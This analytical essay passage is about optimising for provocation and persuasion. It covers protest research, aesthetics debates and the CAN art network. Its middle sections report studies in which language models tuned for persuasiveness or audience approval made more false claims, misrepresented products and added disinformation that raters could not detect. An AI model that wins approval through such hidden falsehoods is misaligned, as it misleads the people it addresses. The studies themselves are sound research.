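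Protesters face a similar choice when they decide how disruptive to be. In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) studied protests that observers see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. In all six experiments, participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics, and in five they also became less supportive of its central cause. Later experiments suggested that observers judged the tactics immoral, then felt less emotional connection to the movement and so identified with it less.

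Sympathisers reacted much like everyone else. Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Willer is a professor, reports that liberals lost some of their support for anti-Trump protesters who blocked carloads of his supporters from reaching a campaign event. Conservatives likewise lost some of their support for anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic.

Activists expected the opposite. Of 121 surveyed in a pilot study, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and the group believed it would increase popular support. If a movement asked its own activists to rate its ideas, their ratings would reflect the same mistake.

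The experiments may still understate the case for extreme protest. All participants read about a protest, whereas a quiet march may get no coverage at all. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that extreme action may do less for support per viewer but reach far more people. That argument works if each viewer becomes slightly more supportive, because a small gain among millions can exceed a larger gain among thousands. If each viewer becomes less supportive, wider coverage adds to the damage, unless getting the issue discussed has value in itself. Comparing extreme and moderate tactics can't establish whether extreme action raises or lowers support, since it shows only that one tactic did worse than the other.

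Willer also allows for exceptions. American civil rights campaigners in the 1960s were highly disruptive but still won popular support, and he suggests that protesters may keep their moral standing when they oppose something very immoral. People can apparently excuse a protest that breaks one norm when another norm supports it, much as a second norm can make a violation in a joke seem benign.

The choice of score therefore affects which protest a campaign favours. A campaign that counts views, as social media feeds do when they rank posts by engagement, will tend to favour the blocked highway. If it measures support instead, it will usually favour the march, even without a rule against offensiveness, because people who take offence report less support. It seems that a search for persuasive messages would limit offensiveness in the same way, as long as it measures persuasion and not attention.

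### More persuasive, less accurate

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, carried out such a search on a large scale. Their three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, most of whom talked with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers had an AI model with web access check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. On a sample of messages, the model's accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

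One way to make the models more persuasive was to change their instructions. They moved opinion by 8.34 points on average when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.60 points, or 27% more, when told to use facts and evidence. Prompts based on storytelling or on the listener's moral values were less effective than the one calling for facts.

Another method, best-of-n, generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and used a reward model to pick the one predicted to shift the person's opinion most. The researchers trained the reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations. This method added 2.32 points for two open models from Meta's Llama family. Methods that altered or filtered a model's output after its initial training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%.

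Most of the changes that increased persuasion also made the claims less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version), prompt for facts instead of other prompts | Increase | 62%, down from 78% |
| GPT-4.5, the same change, second study | Increase | 56%, down from 70% |
| GPT-4.5, the same change, third study | Increase | 72%, down from 82% |
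| Llama models, reward model picks the replies | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |
| Llama models, further training on persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (possibly chance) | +4.89 points |

The last row is an exception in both respects, since training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate but not reliably more persuasive. Among the methods that reduced accuracy, picking replies with a reward model lowered it by about two percentage points, while asking a strong model for facts could lower it by fourteen or more.

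The researchers also used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They contained 22.1 checkable claims each instead of 5.6, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate instead of 16.0%. Multiplying those averages gives between six and seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one, and more than fifteen accurate claims, compared with roughly five.

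The models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested seem to have persuaded people by making many claims, and to have made more errors as they did so. The evidence suggests that the errors themselves did not add to the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points. However, a comparison across all the conditions, which took the total number of claims into account, also found that inaccurate claims brought no extra persuasion.

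The next experiments help explain why listeners did not stop them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people, including championship debaters and professional fundraisers, in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages as short and slow as a debater's, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than coached debaters.

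Across 13 conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but listeners could hardly tell the difference. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with how strongly listeners felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

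These are correlations, and the setting favoured the persuader. Nobody was there to contradict the AI, and a paid participant in a 14-minute chat has little reason to look things up. The effect on opinion also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But persuasion scores usually come from immediate reactions like those in these studies, and those reactions gave almost no information about whether the AI's claims were true.

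### Training on an audience's choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, went further by changing models' weights to suit an audience. They used two fairly small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with about eight billion parameters each. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Every prompt included an instruction to stay true to the source.

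The audience consisted of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, all played by another language model, GPT-4o-mini. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages and each character chose one. *Rejection fine-tuning* trained the model on the message that the majority chose. *Text feedback* also trained it to predict what the characters thought about the two messages.

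El and Zou had each trained model compete against its untrained version on new material and used GPT-4o to check for several kinds of bad content. In the table, the gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for rejection fine-tuning and the second is for text feedback.

| Task and content | Model | Gain in win rate | Rate before training | Rate after training |
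|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.08 / 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.43% / 1.27% |
| | Llama | 6.26 / 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.41% / 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 2.41 / 3.04 | 5.70% | 6.97% / 7.23% |
| | Llama | 4.16 / 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% / 6.41% |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 2.41 / 3.04 | 26.69% | 30.01% / 29.87% |
| | Llama | 4.16 / 4.87 | 23.02% | 24.45% / 24.97% |
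| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 5.44 / 7.51 | 1.66% | 3.97% / 4.79% |
| | Llama | 2.82 / 2.43 | 7.78% | 6.64% / 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | 5.44 / 7.51 | 1.60% | 1.69% / 1.86% |
| | Llama | 2.82 / 2.43 | 0.98% | 1.24% / 1.37% |

El and Zou describe the changes mostly as relative increases, which makes some of them look larger than they are. Under rejection fine-tuning, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57%, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. Sales rose almost not at all, so the added misrepresentation hardly accompanied greater success. The clearest case of the two rising together is Qwen's social media posts under text feedback, which won 57.5% of contests while the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49.

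Llama's posts, by contrast, became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell. That rate started far higher than Qwen's and was still slightly higher after both models were trained. Training for approval therefore doesn't always increase falsehood, and the result may depend on how the model behaved before training.

"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o looked for numbers and statistics that were absent from the source. A correct figure from the model's memory would therefore count, while a false statement without numbers would not. In one example, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80 in its post. In a sales example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material.

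El and Zou also tested a second simulated audience, describing each character by age, sex, income, level of education and urban or rural home instead of a biography. The gains in win rate were about as large as before or larger, but the side effects were generally weaker. Misrepresentation and populist language still increased, by averages of 18% and 19% in relative terms. Disinformation in speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

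They also checked one result with real people. In 520 of 925 choices (56%), participants said the trained Llama's product description would make them more likely to buy than the untrained model's. Only 38 people made these choices, so the choices are not fully independent. The result shows that training on simulated shoppers can produce pitches that appeal to real ones, but not that people prefer false descriptions, because GPT-4o had flagged fewer than 3% of the trained model's pitches. El and Zou acknowledge that real users who know something about a subject might punish fabrication.

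### Visible and hidden violations

Offence and falsehood differ in who can detect them. A *visible violation* is one that the people whose reactions supply the score can notice for themselves, and a *hidden violation* is one they can't. If a poster disgusts its viewers, they support it less and its score drops. If it contains an invented statistic, they may support it more, and the optimiser can't detect the problem from their reactions.

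Even a large penalty for a false claim has little effect when few listeners can tell that the claim is false. Suppose a false claim gains one point of support from each listener who believes it and loses five from each who recognizes it as false. The claim still raises total support as long as fewer than one listener in six recognizes it as false.

Training corrects a visible violation only if enough of those scoring the message object to it. Populist language is easy to see, yet it became more common in the campaign speeches. Training kept whatever the majority of simulated voters preferred, so either most of them liked the language or those who disliked it were outvoted. Those harmed may also be missing from the panel, in which case an offence that is obvious to them may not affect the score. A panel of adults, for example, might have passed the fish-hook posters, which the regulator faulted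 on children's behalf.

If the panel represents everyone who will see the poster and the score measures support, a harder search doesn't have to produce more offensive winners, because the additional offensive drafts it generates will lose. But it will also generate more drafts with convincing false claims, and these can win. A larger panel doesn't solve this, since a thousand shoppers who have never seen the watch case know no more about its material than ten do. A person or program has to compare the pitch with the product description.

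That check should reduce persuasiveness only slightly, because accurate and inaccurate claims seem to persuade about equally well. Unlike a filter for norm-breaking in edgy work, a filter for falsehood would mainly limit how many claims a persuader can make. If only ten true and relevant claims can be made about a policy, an honest persuader has to stop at ten, while a dishonest one can keep adding false ones.

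## Art: when offence counts for or against a work

A poster that offends the people it is meant to persuade has failed, but a novel or photograph can offend much of its audience and still be good. Critics disagree about whether the offence is part of what makes such a work good.

### As close as possible without touching

The psychologist Edward Bullough (1912) begins *'Psychical Distance' as a Factor in Art and as an Aesthetic Principle* with the example of a fog at sea. Most passengers find it frightening, but one who stops thinking about the danger for a moment can enjoy the milky air and the strange quiet. Bullough called this shift *psychical distance*. The viewer puts the thing "out of gear" with practical needs but may still feel strongly about it.

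People can be too close to a work or too distant from it. Suppose a man who suspects his wife of infidelity goes to see *Othello*. His own jealousy ought to help him understand the play, but he thinks about his marriage instead. He is *under-distanced*, and people in that state tend to call a work harrowing or repulsive. *Over-distanced* work seems artificial, empty or absurd.

Bullough thought the best point was "the utmost decrease of Distance without its disappearance". In his view, the jealous husband would get more out of *Othello* than anyone else in the theatre if he could only keep his mind on the play. So for a single viewer, Bullough placed the best art right beside the line, the claim that the averages for jokes failed to support. He argued from examples and ran no experiments.

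Bullough also thought that the limit varies from person to person and that artists can bear much less distance than the public. He wrote that sexual matters normally fall beyond the average person's limit, while topical subjects and doubts about accepted morals come "dangerously near" it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aesthetic Attitude* applies this to Andres Serrano's *Piss Christ*, a photograph of a crucifix in urine, in which non-artists may see only sacrilege. If Bullough was right, a charity that lets its designers decide how close to the limit its posters should come will get posters that the public can't bear, much as managers misjudge which jokes their staff find harmless.

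The philosopher George Dickie replied in 1964 that distancing doesn't exist. Lemos (2020), in *Moral Aspects' Aesthetic Relevance*, calls him the most influential critic of theories of this kind. In passages quoted in *George Dickie—The Myth of the Aesthetic Attitude* (2025), a blog commentary on his paper, Dickie says the jealous husband is not paying attention to the play, and neither is a spectator who thinks only about the stagecraft, whom Bullough's followers called over-distanced. He calls these "two different cases of inattention" and says that talk of a special mental act explains nothing further.

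Dickie also disputed an example from Sheila Dawson, who defended Bullough. She claimed that when Peter Pan asks the audience to clap if they believe in fairies, most children are unhappy because the magic has gone. Dickie thought that children loved the moment. The philosopher Susanne Langer remembered being miserable at that point as a child, while all the other children clapped and laughed.

Dickie's account is simpler, but it doesn't explain why this husband loses track of this play. As the blog commentary points out, he might have had no trouble following a play about something else. The match between the story and his own life distracts him, and Dickie's objection doesn't refute that part of Bullough's idea. Researchers can ask viewers whether they kept their attention on a work and what drew it away, but distance, like provocativeness, has no unit of measurement.

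### Does a moral flaw make art worse?

Bullough was interested in what happens in the viewer. Philosophers later debated whether a moral flaw in a novel or film also makes it worse as art, and they have defended four main answers.

*Autonomism* is the view that a work's moral merits or flaws do not affect its value as art. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Criticism of Art* gives Oscar Wilde as a radical example, since he held that moral questions have no place in judging art. One argument for this view is that only features shared by all art can matter to art as such, and some art, such as a string quartet, has no moral content. Moderate autonomists such as James Anderson and Jeffrey Dean accept that people may judge a novel morally, but say that its moral merits or flaws never make it a better or worse novel.

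The philosopher Noël Carroll objects that readers need moral understanding to follow a story. Every story leaves gaps for readers to fill, and a reader with no idea what counts as unkind would miss much of Jane Austen's *Emma*. A storyteller who misjudges readers' moral reactions has therefore made a mistake in storytelling.

Carroll's own view, *moderate moralism*, is that a moral flaw is sometimes an artistic flaw too. One example is *Triumph of the Will*, Leni Riefenstahl's film glorifying Hitler. Morally sensitive viewers may admire the camera work, but they can't share the film's central vision, so that vision makes the film both wicked and unsuccessful. Carroll stresses that these viewers try to respond and find that they can't, rather than refusing to.

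Critics answer that the failed response, not the immorality, damages the film. Stear, in *Fatal Prescription*, compares this to setting off a motion sensor by dancing the Macarena. The movement triggers the sensor, and the dance is just one way of moving. Carroll also has to say whose response counts, because audiences in wartime may cheer for things that ought to repel them. He appeals to morally sensitive viewers. But as the philosopher Oliver Conolly argued, such viewers would react against every moral flaw, so Carroll's claim that moral flaws sometimes damage a work would become the claim that they always do.

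Berys Gaut argues that any moral flaw relevant to a work as art makes it worse to some extent, a view he calls *ethicism*. A work *prescribes* a response when it presents that response as the right one, as a comedy does with amusement. If the prescribed response would be unethical, the audience has a reason not to have it, and Gaut counts that as a failure of the work. Other merits can outweigh the failure, so he can still call an immoral work great. He also allows that removing the flaw might make some works worse overall.

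Daniel Jacobson attacks the argument in his review of Gaut's *Art, Emotion and Ethics* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Gaut imagines a comedy full of hilarious but vicious jokes. The audience sits in silence because laughing would be wrong, and Gaut says the comedy therefore fails as art. Jacobson replies that the jokes are still hilarious, since Gaut has just said so. A reason not to laugh is not always a reason to think a joke unfunny. Similarly, the risk of losing a promotion is a reason not to get angry with the boss, but it doesn't show that the boss has behaved well.

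Stear finds another problem, which is that "prescribe" can mean either trying to get a response to the fiction or endorsing that response towards real people. In *The Importance of Being Earnest*, Lady Bracknell remarks that losing both parents "looks like carelessness". Wilde can try to get a laugh with the line without endorsing laughter at real orphans. Stear argues that endorsing an unethical response is a moral flaw and failing to get a response is an artistic one, so Gaut's argument works only by conflating the two. A judge model asked whether a script "encourages cruelty" needs the same distinction, or it may reject every joke about something cruel.

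*Immoralism* is the view that a moral flaw can make a work better. Jacobson defended it in his 1997 essay "In Praise of Immoral Art", though he prefers to call his position anti-theoretical, because he thinks that moral flaws help some works and harm others, with no general rule. (Frank Sibley had similarly argued that no list of plain features guarantees an aesthetic quality such as grace.)

One of Jacobson's arguments concerns an Emily Dickinson poem that recommends telling the truth indirectly. Jacobson argues that even if this advice is immoral, it is not a blemish, because changing it would produce a different poem rather than an improved version of the same one. Harold (2008), in *Immoralism and the Valence Constraint*, answers that a poem made entirely of clichés would also become a different poem without them, yet the clichés are still flaws. Jacobson's argument matters even less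 to someone choosing between drafts of a poster, who is happy to swap one for another.

Matthew Kieran's 2003 essay "Forbidden Knowledge" argues that a story can teach people what it feels like to enjoy bullying someone, or to live by the gangsters' code in the film *Goodfellas*, in which outsiders don't matter. Kieran thinks it is morally bad to delight in such thoughts. But they give an understanding that the victim's point of view can't, and he counts that understanding as an artistic merit.

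Harold doubts that the delight is wrong. Laughing at an imaginary massacre does not come at any real person's expense, and he sees no harm in it unless it changes how people behave or what they are like. He also asks why the understanding should not count as a moral benefit. If it does, the work may have no moral flaw for the immoralist to praise.

Eaton (2012), in *Robust Immoralism*, begins with her affection for Tony Soprano, the mob boss in a television series, whom she also calls a murderer, a thief and a racist. She calls such a character a *rough hero*, someone audiences condemn but still like or admire. *不道徳主義再考* ("Immoralism Reconsidered", 2024) explains why Eaton thinks these characters can make a work better. People resist imagining that a wicked person is admirable, though they can easily imagine time travel. A work that overcomes this resistance without letting them forget how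 bad the character is has achieved something difficult, which it could not have done with a nicer hero.

Of the immoralist arguments, Eaton's comes closest to the charity's request for something provocative, because the achievement depends on a norm that the audience still holds. But viewers' unease about liking Tony doesn't prove that the series is immoral, and it may do them good. Veldran's *Pulling for Moralism* (2022) examines how immoral characters might improve people's moral intuitions. *Immoral Artistry?* argues that immoralists, with Eaton as the main exception, fail to explain convincingly how immorality could work as an artistic technique. It then criticises her account too.

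### Because of the offence, or in spite of it

Each of the four positions suggests a different way to write an objective for art.

| Position | Effect of a moral flaw on artistic quality | What this suggests for an objective |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomism | None | Score the art alone, and set any moral limit separately |
| Moderate moralism | Sometimes lowers it | Penalise a flaw when it stops the audience responding as intended |
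| Ethicism | Lowers it whenever the flaw is relevant to the art | Always subtract something, but let other merits outweigh it |
| Immoralism | May lower it or raise it | Avoid a fixed penalty and judge each work as a whole |

On the first three views, a great immoral work is great despite its immorality or regardless of it. Only immoralists say that a work can be great because of its immorality. *Moral Vices as Artistic Virtues* (Patridge, 2007) discusses two cases that show the difference. Critics praise D. W. Griffith's film *The Birth of a Nation* for its technical advances and condemn its racist message. Another director could use the same techniques in a film without the racism.

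The hero of Alexander Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, a cynic, rejects a woman who loves him, falls in love with her years later and is rejected in turn. Many readers take this as a moral lesson. Patridge argues that the book can also be read as a tragedy about a man who wasn't cynical enough, but only if readers see his cynicism as heroic. On this reading, an editor who removed the cynicism would remove the tragedy. A fixed penalty for moral flaws would therefore do little harm in Griffith's case but ruin Pushkin's book, even though Griffith's film is far more offensive.

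These philosophers are arguing about moral flaws, which differ from violations of norms. A picture can outrage a church without wronging anyone, and an ethicist can praise a work for breaking an unjust norm. So even if ethicism is correct, the charity can ask for a provocative poster without asking for a worse one.

### *Lolita* judged four ways

Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* is a good test of the four positions because its narrator, Humbert Humbert, describes his sexual obsession with a young girl in beautiful prose. Harold discusses the opening, where Humbert plays with the sound of the girl's name and readers may find themselves saying it slowly to feel how the tongue moves. The pleasure readers take in the language might draw them into sympathy with Humbert. Harold adds that it would be extremely hard to show that reading the book harms anyone's character.

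An autonomist can praise the sound of the passage and treat the book's morality as a separate question. But readers who don't judge Humbert morally will miss much of what is going on, including the contrast between how he speaks and what he does.

A moderate moralist would ask whether morally sensitive readers can respond as the novel requires. If they can enjoy the prose and still be horrified by the man, the subject has not damaged the novel as art. If they can't get past the first chapter, the novel may be flawed, or it may be, as Bullough would have said, too close for those readers.

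An ethicist judges Lolita by the attitude of the whole novel, not the narrator's. Gaut often defends disturbing works by arguing that they seduce readers into sympathising with vice and then show them their mistake. On that reading, Humbert's charm serves a moral purpose and counts in the book's favour. Jacobson thinks Gaut uses this defence too freely and that some of his interpretations are strained.

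An immoralist could say that imagining Humbert's life from the inside gives knowledge that a more decent narrator couldn't offer. Humbert would also fit one of Eaton's types of rough hero, "the likeable sex criminal". Harold's objection applies here too, since imagining or even enjoying Humbert's view is different from adopting it.

All four can agree that *Lolita* is a great novel, so a high rating doesn't settle which of them is right. This matters when such ratings train a reward model. A draft that exposes Humbert more clearly might be better if the ethicist is right, while one that makes him more seductive might be better if the immoralist is. To determine which change is an improvement, an optimiser would need ratings of different versions, not just of the finished novel.

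### Why shock wears off

The same image shocks less on the tenth viewing than on the first, so its offence is not the fixed property this section has so far assumed. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne tried to explain liking by *arousal potential*, how strongly something tends to excite or alert people. *CAN* (Elgammal, Liu and colleagues, 2017), a paper about a system for generating art, summarises his theory. Berlyne thought the most important sources of arousal in art were novelty, surprise, complexity, ambiguity and puzzlement. Too little arousal potential bores people and too much repels them, so liking peaks at a moderate level. Repetition weakens the response, an effect called *habituation*.

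The psychologist Colin Martindale used habituation to explain the history of art. Artists who keep making the same kind of work lose their audience's interest, so they have to keep raising the arousal potential of their work. They raise it as little as they can, because too large a jump would put people off. When they have used up what a style allows, they break with it.

The evidence for Berlyne's curve is mixed. The visitors who enjoyed the haunted house most felt a moderate amount of fear, which fits the curve. The ratings that Elgammal and colleagues collected for four sets of pictures also fit it loosely. The least novel set (2.69 on a scale from 1 to 5) was the least liked (2.95), and the most novel set (3.27) was liked slightly less than a set rated 3.03 for novelty (3.30 against 3.38). But four averages so close together can't establish a curve. Martindale himself turned against this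 part of the theory. In 1990 he, Kathleen Moore and Jonathan Borkum reported experiments in which meaningfulness mattered more to liking than Berlyne's sources of arousal did.

Martindale's history is harder to test. If art has become more shocking over time, habituation could be the reason, but so could weaker censorship or competition for attention. The lawyer and critic Anthony Julius argued in *Transgressions* (2002) that the tradition of transgressive art had largely exhausted itself. Visitors who go to a gallery expecting to be shocked may see a broken taboo as the norm there, so the work is no longer edgy to them.

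Even modest habituation adds up. Suppose each campaign makes an equally strong image feel 10% weaker the next time. To keep the felt shock constant, the charity has to make each image about 11% stronger than the last, and after ten campaigns the image will be nearly three times as strong as the first. If everyone's limits move outward at the same rate, the number of people who object won't rise. But a written rule stays where it was, and so do the limits of people who missed the earlier campaigns.

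The charity faces a different problem depending on whether staff or a reward model scores the drafts. Staff who look through a thousand drafts will get used to shocking pictures before the public does, so they may pick one that the public can't bear. A reward model has the opposite problem, because its scores stay fixed while the public's reactions change, so they go out of date as ratings of topical jokes do. New ratings from fresh viewers would help with both problems.

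### A network that rewarded breaking with style

Elgammal and colleagues turned Martindale's idea into an objective for a machine. They started from a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. A generator makes images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator is rewarded when the discriminator mistakes its images for real ones, so it learns to imitate its training images, and nothing rewards it for departing from them.

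Their *creative adversarial network* (CAN) added a second test. They trained the discriminator on about 75,000 paintings from the WikiArt website, labelled with 25 styles such as Baroque and Cubism, so that it learned to recognise both art and styles. The generator had to produce images that the discriminator accepted as art but could not place in any one style. If *a* is the probability that the discriminator gives to an image being real art, *p_k* the probability that it gives to style *k*, and *K* the number of styles, the generator tries to minimise

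log(1 − a) − Σ_k [(1/K) log p_k + (1 − 1/K) log(1 − p_k)].

The first part of the objective gets smaller as the image looks more like art. The second part is smallest when the discriminator gives every style the same probability, 1/K, here 4%, and it grows without limit as the probability of any one style approaches 100%. The objective therefore favours images that resemble existing art but don't clearly belong to any of its styles.

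Optimizing the second part harder can't keep moving an image away from art, because the score peaks when the discriminator finds all the styles equally likely. Most scores for shock have no such maximum. The charity could imitate the method by looking for posters that split a panel evenly on whether they are acceptable, but half the panel would then find the winning poster unacceptable.

In the first viewer study, 18 people recruited online said whether an artist or a computer had made each image and how much they liked it. In the second, viewers answered other questions first, and the images from the ordinary GAN were sharper.

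| Images | "By an artist", first study | Liking (1 to 5), first study | "By an artist", second study | Liking (1 to 5), second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | 53% | 3.2 | 75% | 3.30 |
| Ordinary GAN | 35% | 2.8 | 65% | 3.23 |
| Abstract Expressionist paintings | 85% | 3.3 | 85% | 3.38 |
| Paintings from the Art Basel fair, 2016 | 41% | 2.8 | 48% | 2.95 |

People took CAN's images for human work more often than they did paintings from a leading contemporary art fair. But the comparison favoured CAN, because the researchers had left out fair paintings with clear figures or obvious brush strokes, which would have shown that a person made them. People also liked CAN's images more than the ordinary GAN's, but this difference nearly disappeared once the GAN's images were sharper.

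In a third study, 21 people rated how intentional, structured, communicative and inspiring pictures seemed. CAN's images scored higher than the artists' work on all four, which surprised Elgammal and colleagues. They wondered whether the viewers preferred older styles, in which case the high ratings might mean the images were not very creative.

The most direct test of CAN's reward for avoiding established styles compared CAN with a version of the same network that learned styles but lacked that reward. Art history students who saw the images in pairs chose CAN's as more novel 59% of the time and as more appealing 60% of the time. This supports the idea that moderate deviation can make pictures both more novel and more attractive. However, the other network produced dreamlike portraits and landscapes, so the students may just have preferred a good abstract picture to a poor portrait.

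Elgammal later developed the system under the name AICAN and showed its pictures in galleries. *Diffusion models*, which build an image by gradually removing noise, have since replaced GANs for most image generation. Researchers have also tried rewarding diffusion models for ambiguous style, but developers more often tune them with reward models, which do not explicitly favour departures from the familiar.

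CAN also did not habituate, although its designers based it on a theory of habituation. A finished network keeps producing the same sort of image however often people have seen it, unless someone retrains it on newer art. CAN also measured departure from style rather than offence, and such a departure breaks an aesthetic norm at most. A blasphemous scene in perfect Baroque style would therefore have scored badly, and an abstract blur could have scored very well without upsetting anyone.

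## Whether any rule can state what makes a transgression succeed

CAN's formula rewards a picture for fitting no single style, whether the departure is inspired or pointless. A better formula might separate the two. But ideas from aesthetics and moral philosophy suggest an argument that no formula could, for art or for any other transgressive work. It has three premises:

1. Whether a transgression succeeds depends on an evaluative judgement that the breach was warranted, or at least acceptable.
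2. No finite list of non-evaluative features, such as words, colours or subjects, tracks that judgement.
3. A specification must be such a list.

If all three are true, nobody can specify an objective like "provocative, but in a good way".

The first premise fits jokes and protests. People laugh at violations that they also judge harmless, and they may excuse a disruptive protest because its cause is just. But the premise is ambiguous. A transgression might succeed because its audience accepts it, or because it deserves their acceptance. The charity can use a survey to find out whether people accept a poster, even though each answer is an evaluation. The survey is only evidence of whether the poster deserves acceptance, since a crowd can enjoy a poster that humiliates people who are trying to quit. The argument is stronger if success means deserving acceptance, but it keeps some force either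 way, because the public's reaction also depends on features of the poster that the charity may be unable to specify.

### Delicate or insipid

The best-known defence of the premise about lists is Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959). Sibley calls a term *aesthetic* if people need taste or sensitivity to apply it, as with "delicate", "garish" and "moving". Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a vase is pale pink and slightly curved. Such plain features make the vase delicate, and a good critic can point them out. But Sibley denies that any description in plain terms, however full, guarantees that a vase is delicate.

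He contrasts "delicate" with "intelligent". Nobody can list everything that counts as intelligence, but each item on the list can only count in favour. Skill at chess, for example, is never a reason to call someone unintelligent, and nobody can deny that a person with enough such abilities is intelligent. "Delicate" works differently because pale colours and slim lines are typical of insipid things as well as delicate ones, so a vase can have all the typical features of delicacy and still be insipid. Similarly, a patch of colour that makes one picture succeed can spoil another.

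Sibley doesn't discuss edginess, but it too shares its typical features with other qualities. Swearing and taboo subjects are as typical of crass posters as of edgy ones. Walton, in *Aesthetic Properties* (2020), includes "provocative" with "witty" and "subtle" among the qualities that a reader can perceive without reasoning from the features of the text.

Sibley concedes that plain features can rule an aesthetic term out. A picture consisting of one or two very pale bars on a fawn background can't be garish. Within a narrow range of objects, a rule may even rank them, as when thinner glass is more delicate. He also allows that an extreme description, such as that of a face with one red eye, one missing eye and a nose covered in warts, might guarantee that the face is ugly. Perhaps some descriptions likewise guarantee that a poster is unacceptable. Rules would then work best far from the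 line between acceptable and unacceptable, but a search for provocative posters produces most of its candidates close to that line.

He also imagines a man who wants to hide that he has no taste. By observing carefully, the man works out some generalisations and often says the right thing. But a slight change in an object can ruin his calculations without warning. People can also tell him that something is delicate when it isn't, and he won't notice that they invented the explanation.

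Sibley argues that this man has no idea what delicacy is. The charity may not care, provided that he is usually right, and Sibley admits that he might be. The argument therefore supports the claim that no list *guarantees* an aesthetic quality much better than the claim that no list *predicts* one. A reward model only has to predict, but it has the weakness Sibley describes, because a small change can make it fail and it gives no sign that it has failed.

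### Features outside the work

Kendall Walton's 1970 paper "Categories of Art" offers one explanation of why such lists fail. Walton imagined a society without painting, whose artists make "guernicas", reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* and surfaces that stick out from the wall in different ways. Picasso's own picture would count there as a perfectly flat guernica (the passage appears in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression*, 2020). Members of that society would take the figures for granted and notice the flatness. Walton thought the picture might seem cold or dull to them, though it seems violent and disturbing to us.

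In his terms, a feature is *standard* if it helps to place a work in a category, *contra-standard* if it tends to exclude the work, and *variable* if it does neither. Flatness is standard for paintings and variable for guernicas. In the symposium that Cavedon-Taylor introduces in *"Categories of Art" at 50* (2020), Madeleine Ransom says that contra-standard features may make a work seem shocking. That would explain how silence can be provocative. In 1952 John Cage presented a piano piece in which the pianist plays nothing for four and a half minutes, and it angered part of the audience. Silence contains nothing offensive, so even Sibley's point that plain features can rule a quality out is less secure for provocativeness than for garishness.

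Walton's reply helps whoever is specifying the objective, because a rule can include facts about a work's context. According to Walton, the right category for a work depends partly on what its maker intended and on which categories its society recognised, both of which are ordinary historical facts. A rule could treat nudity as contra-standard on a bus shelter but not in a life-drawing class.

But Walton does not claim that the longer list would be sufficient. He thinks people learn to see a work in its category through exposure to many other works of that kind, and that being told the right category isn't enough. Ransom compares this to learning to recognise dogs. She points out that experts who learn this way may misjudge the first work of a new kind, as when people judged the first Fauvist paintings by Impressionist standards, or may have learned from a biased sample. A scorer that learns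 from rated posters can make both mistakes.

### Is there a pattern to learn?

John McDowell defended a similar claim about moral concepts in his 1981 paper "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following". He argued against non-cognitivists, who think that moral language expresses attitudes rather than stating facts. As Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* (2010), non-cognitivists separate a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates, into a description and an attitude. On this view, "cruel" means something like "causes suffering in such-and-such a way", plus disapproval. An outsider who didn't see what was wrong with cruelty would then still be able to learn the description and use it to identify new cases.

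McDowell doubted that an outsider who lacks a community's moral ideas could work out what it counts as cruel. A joke, a silence and a birthday present can all be cruel, and they may have nothing in common that anyone could describe without moral ideas. Philosophers call this *shapelessness*, because the category has no shape when described in non-moral terms. Shapelessness is compatible with the principle that two things can't differ in value without differing in some other way. If one shocking poster is warranted and another is not, there must be some other difference between them, but that difference may not matter in the next pair.

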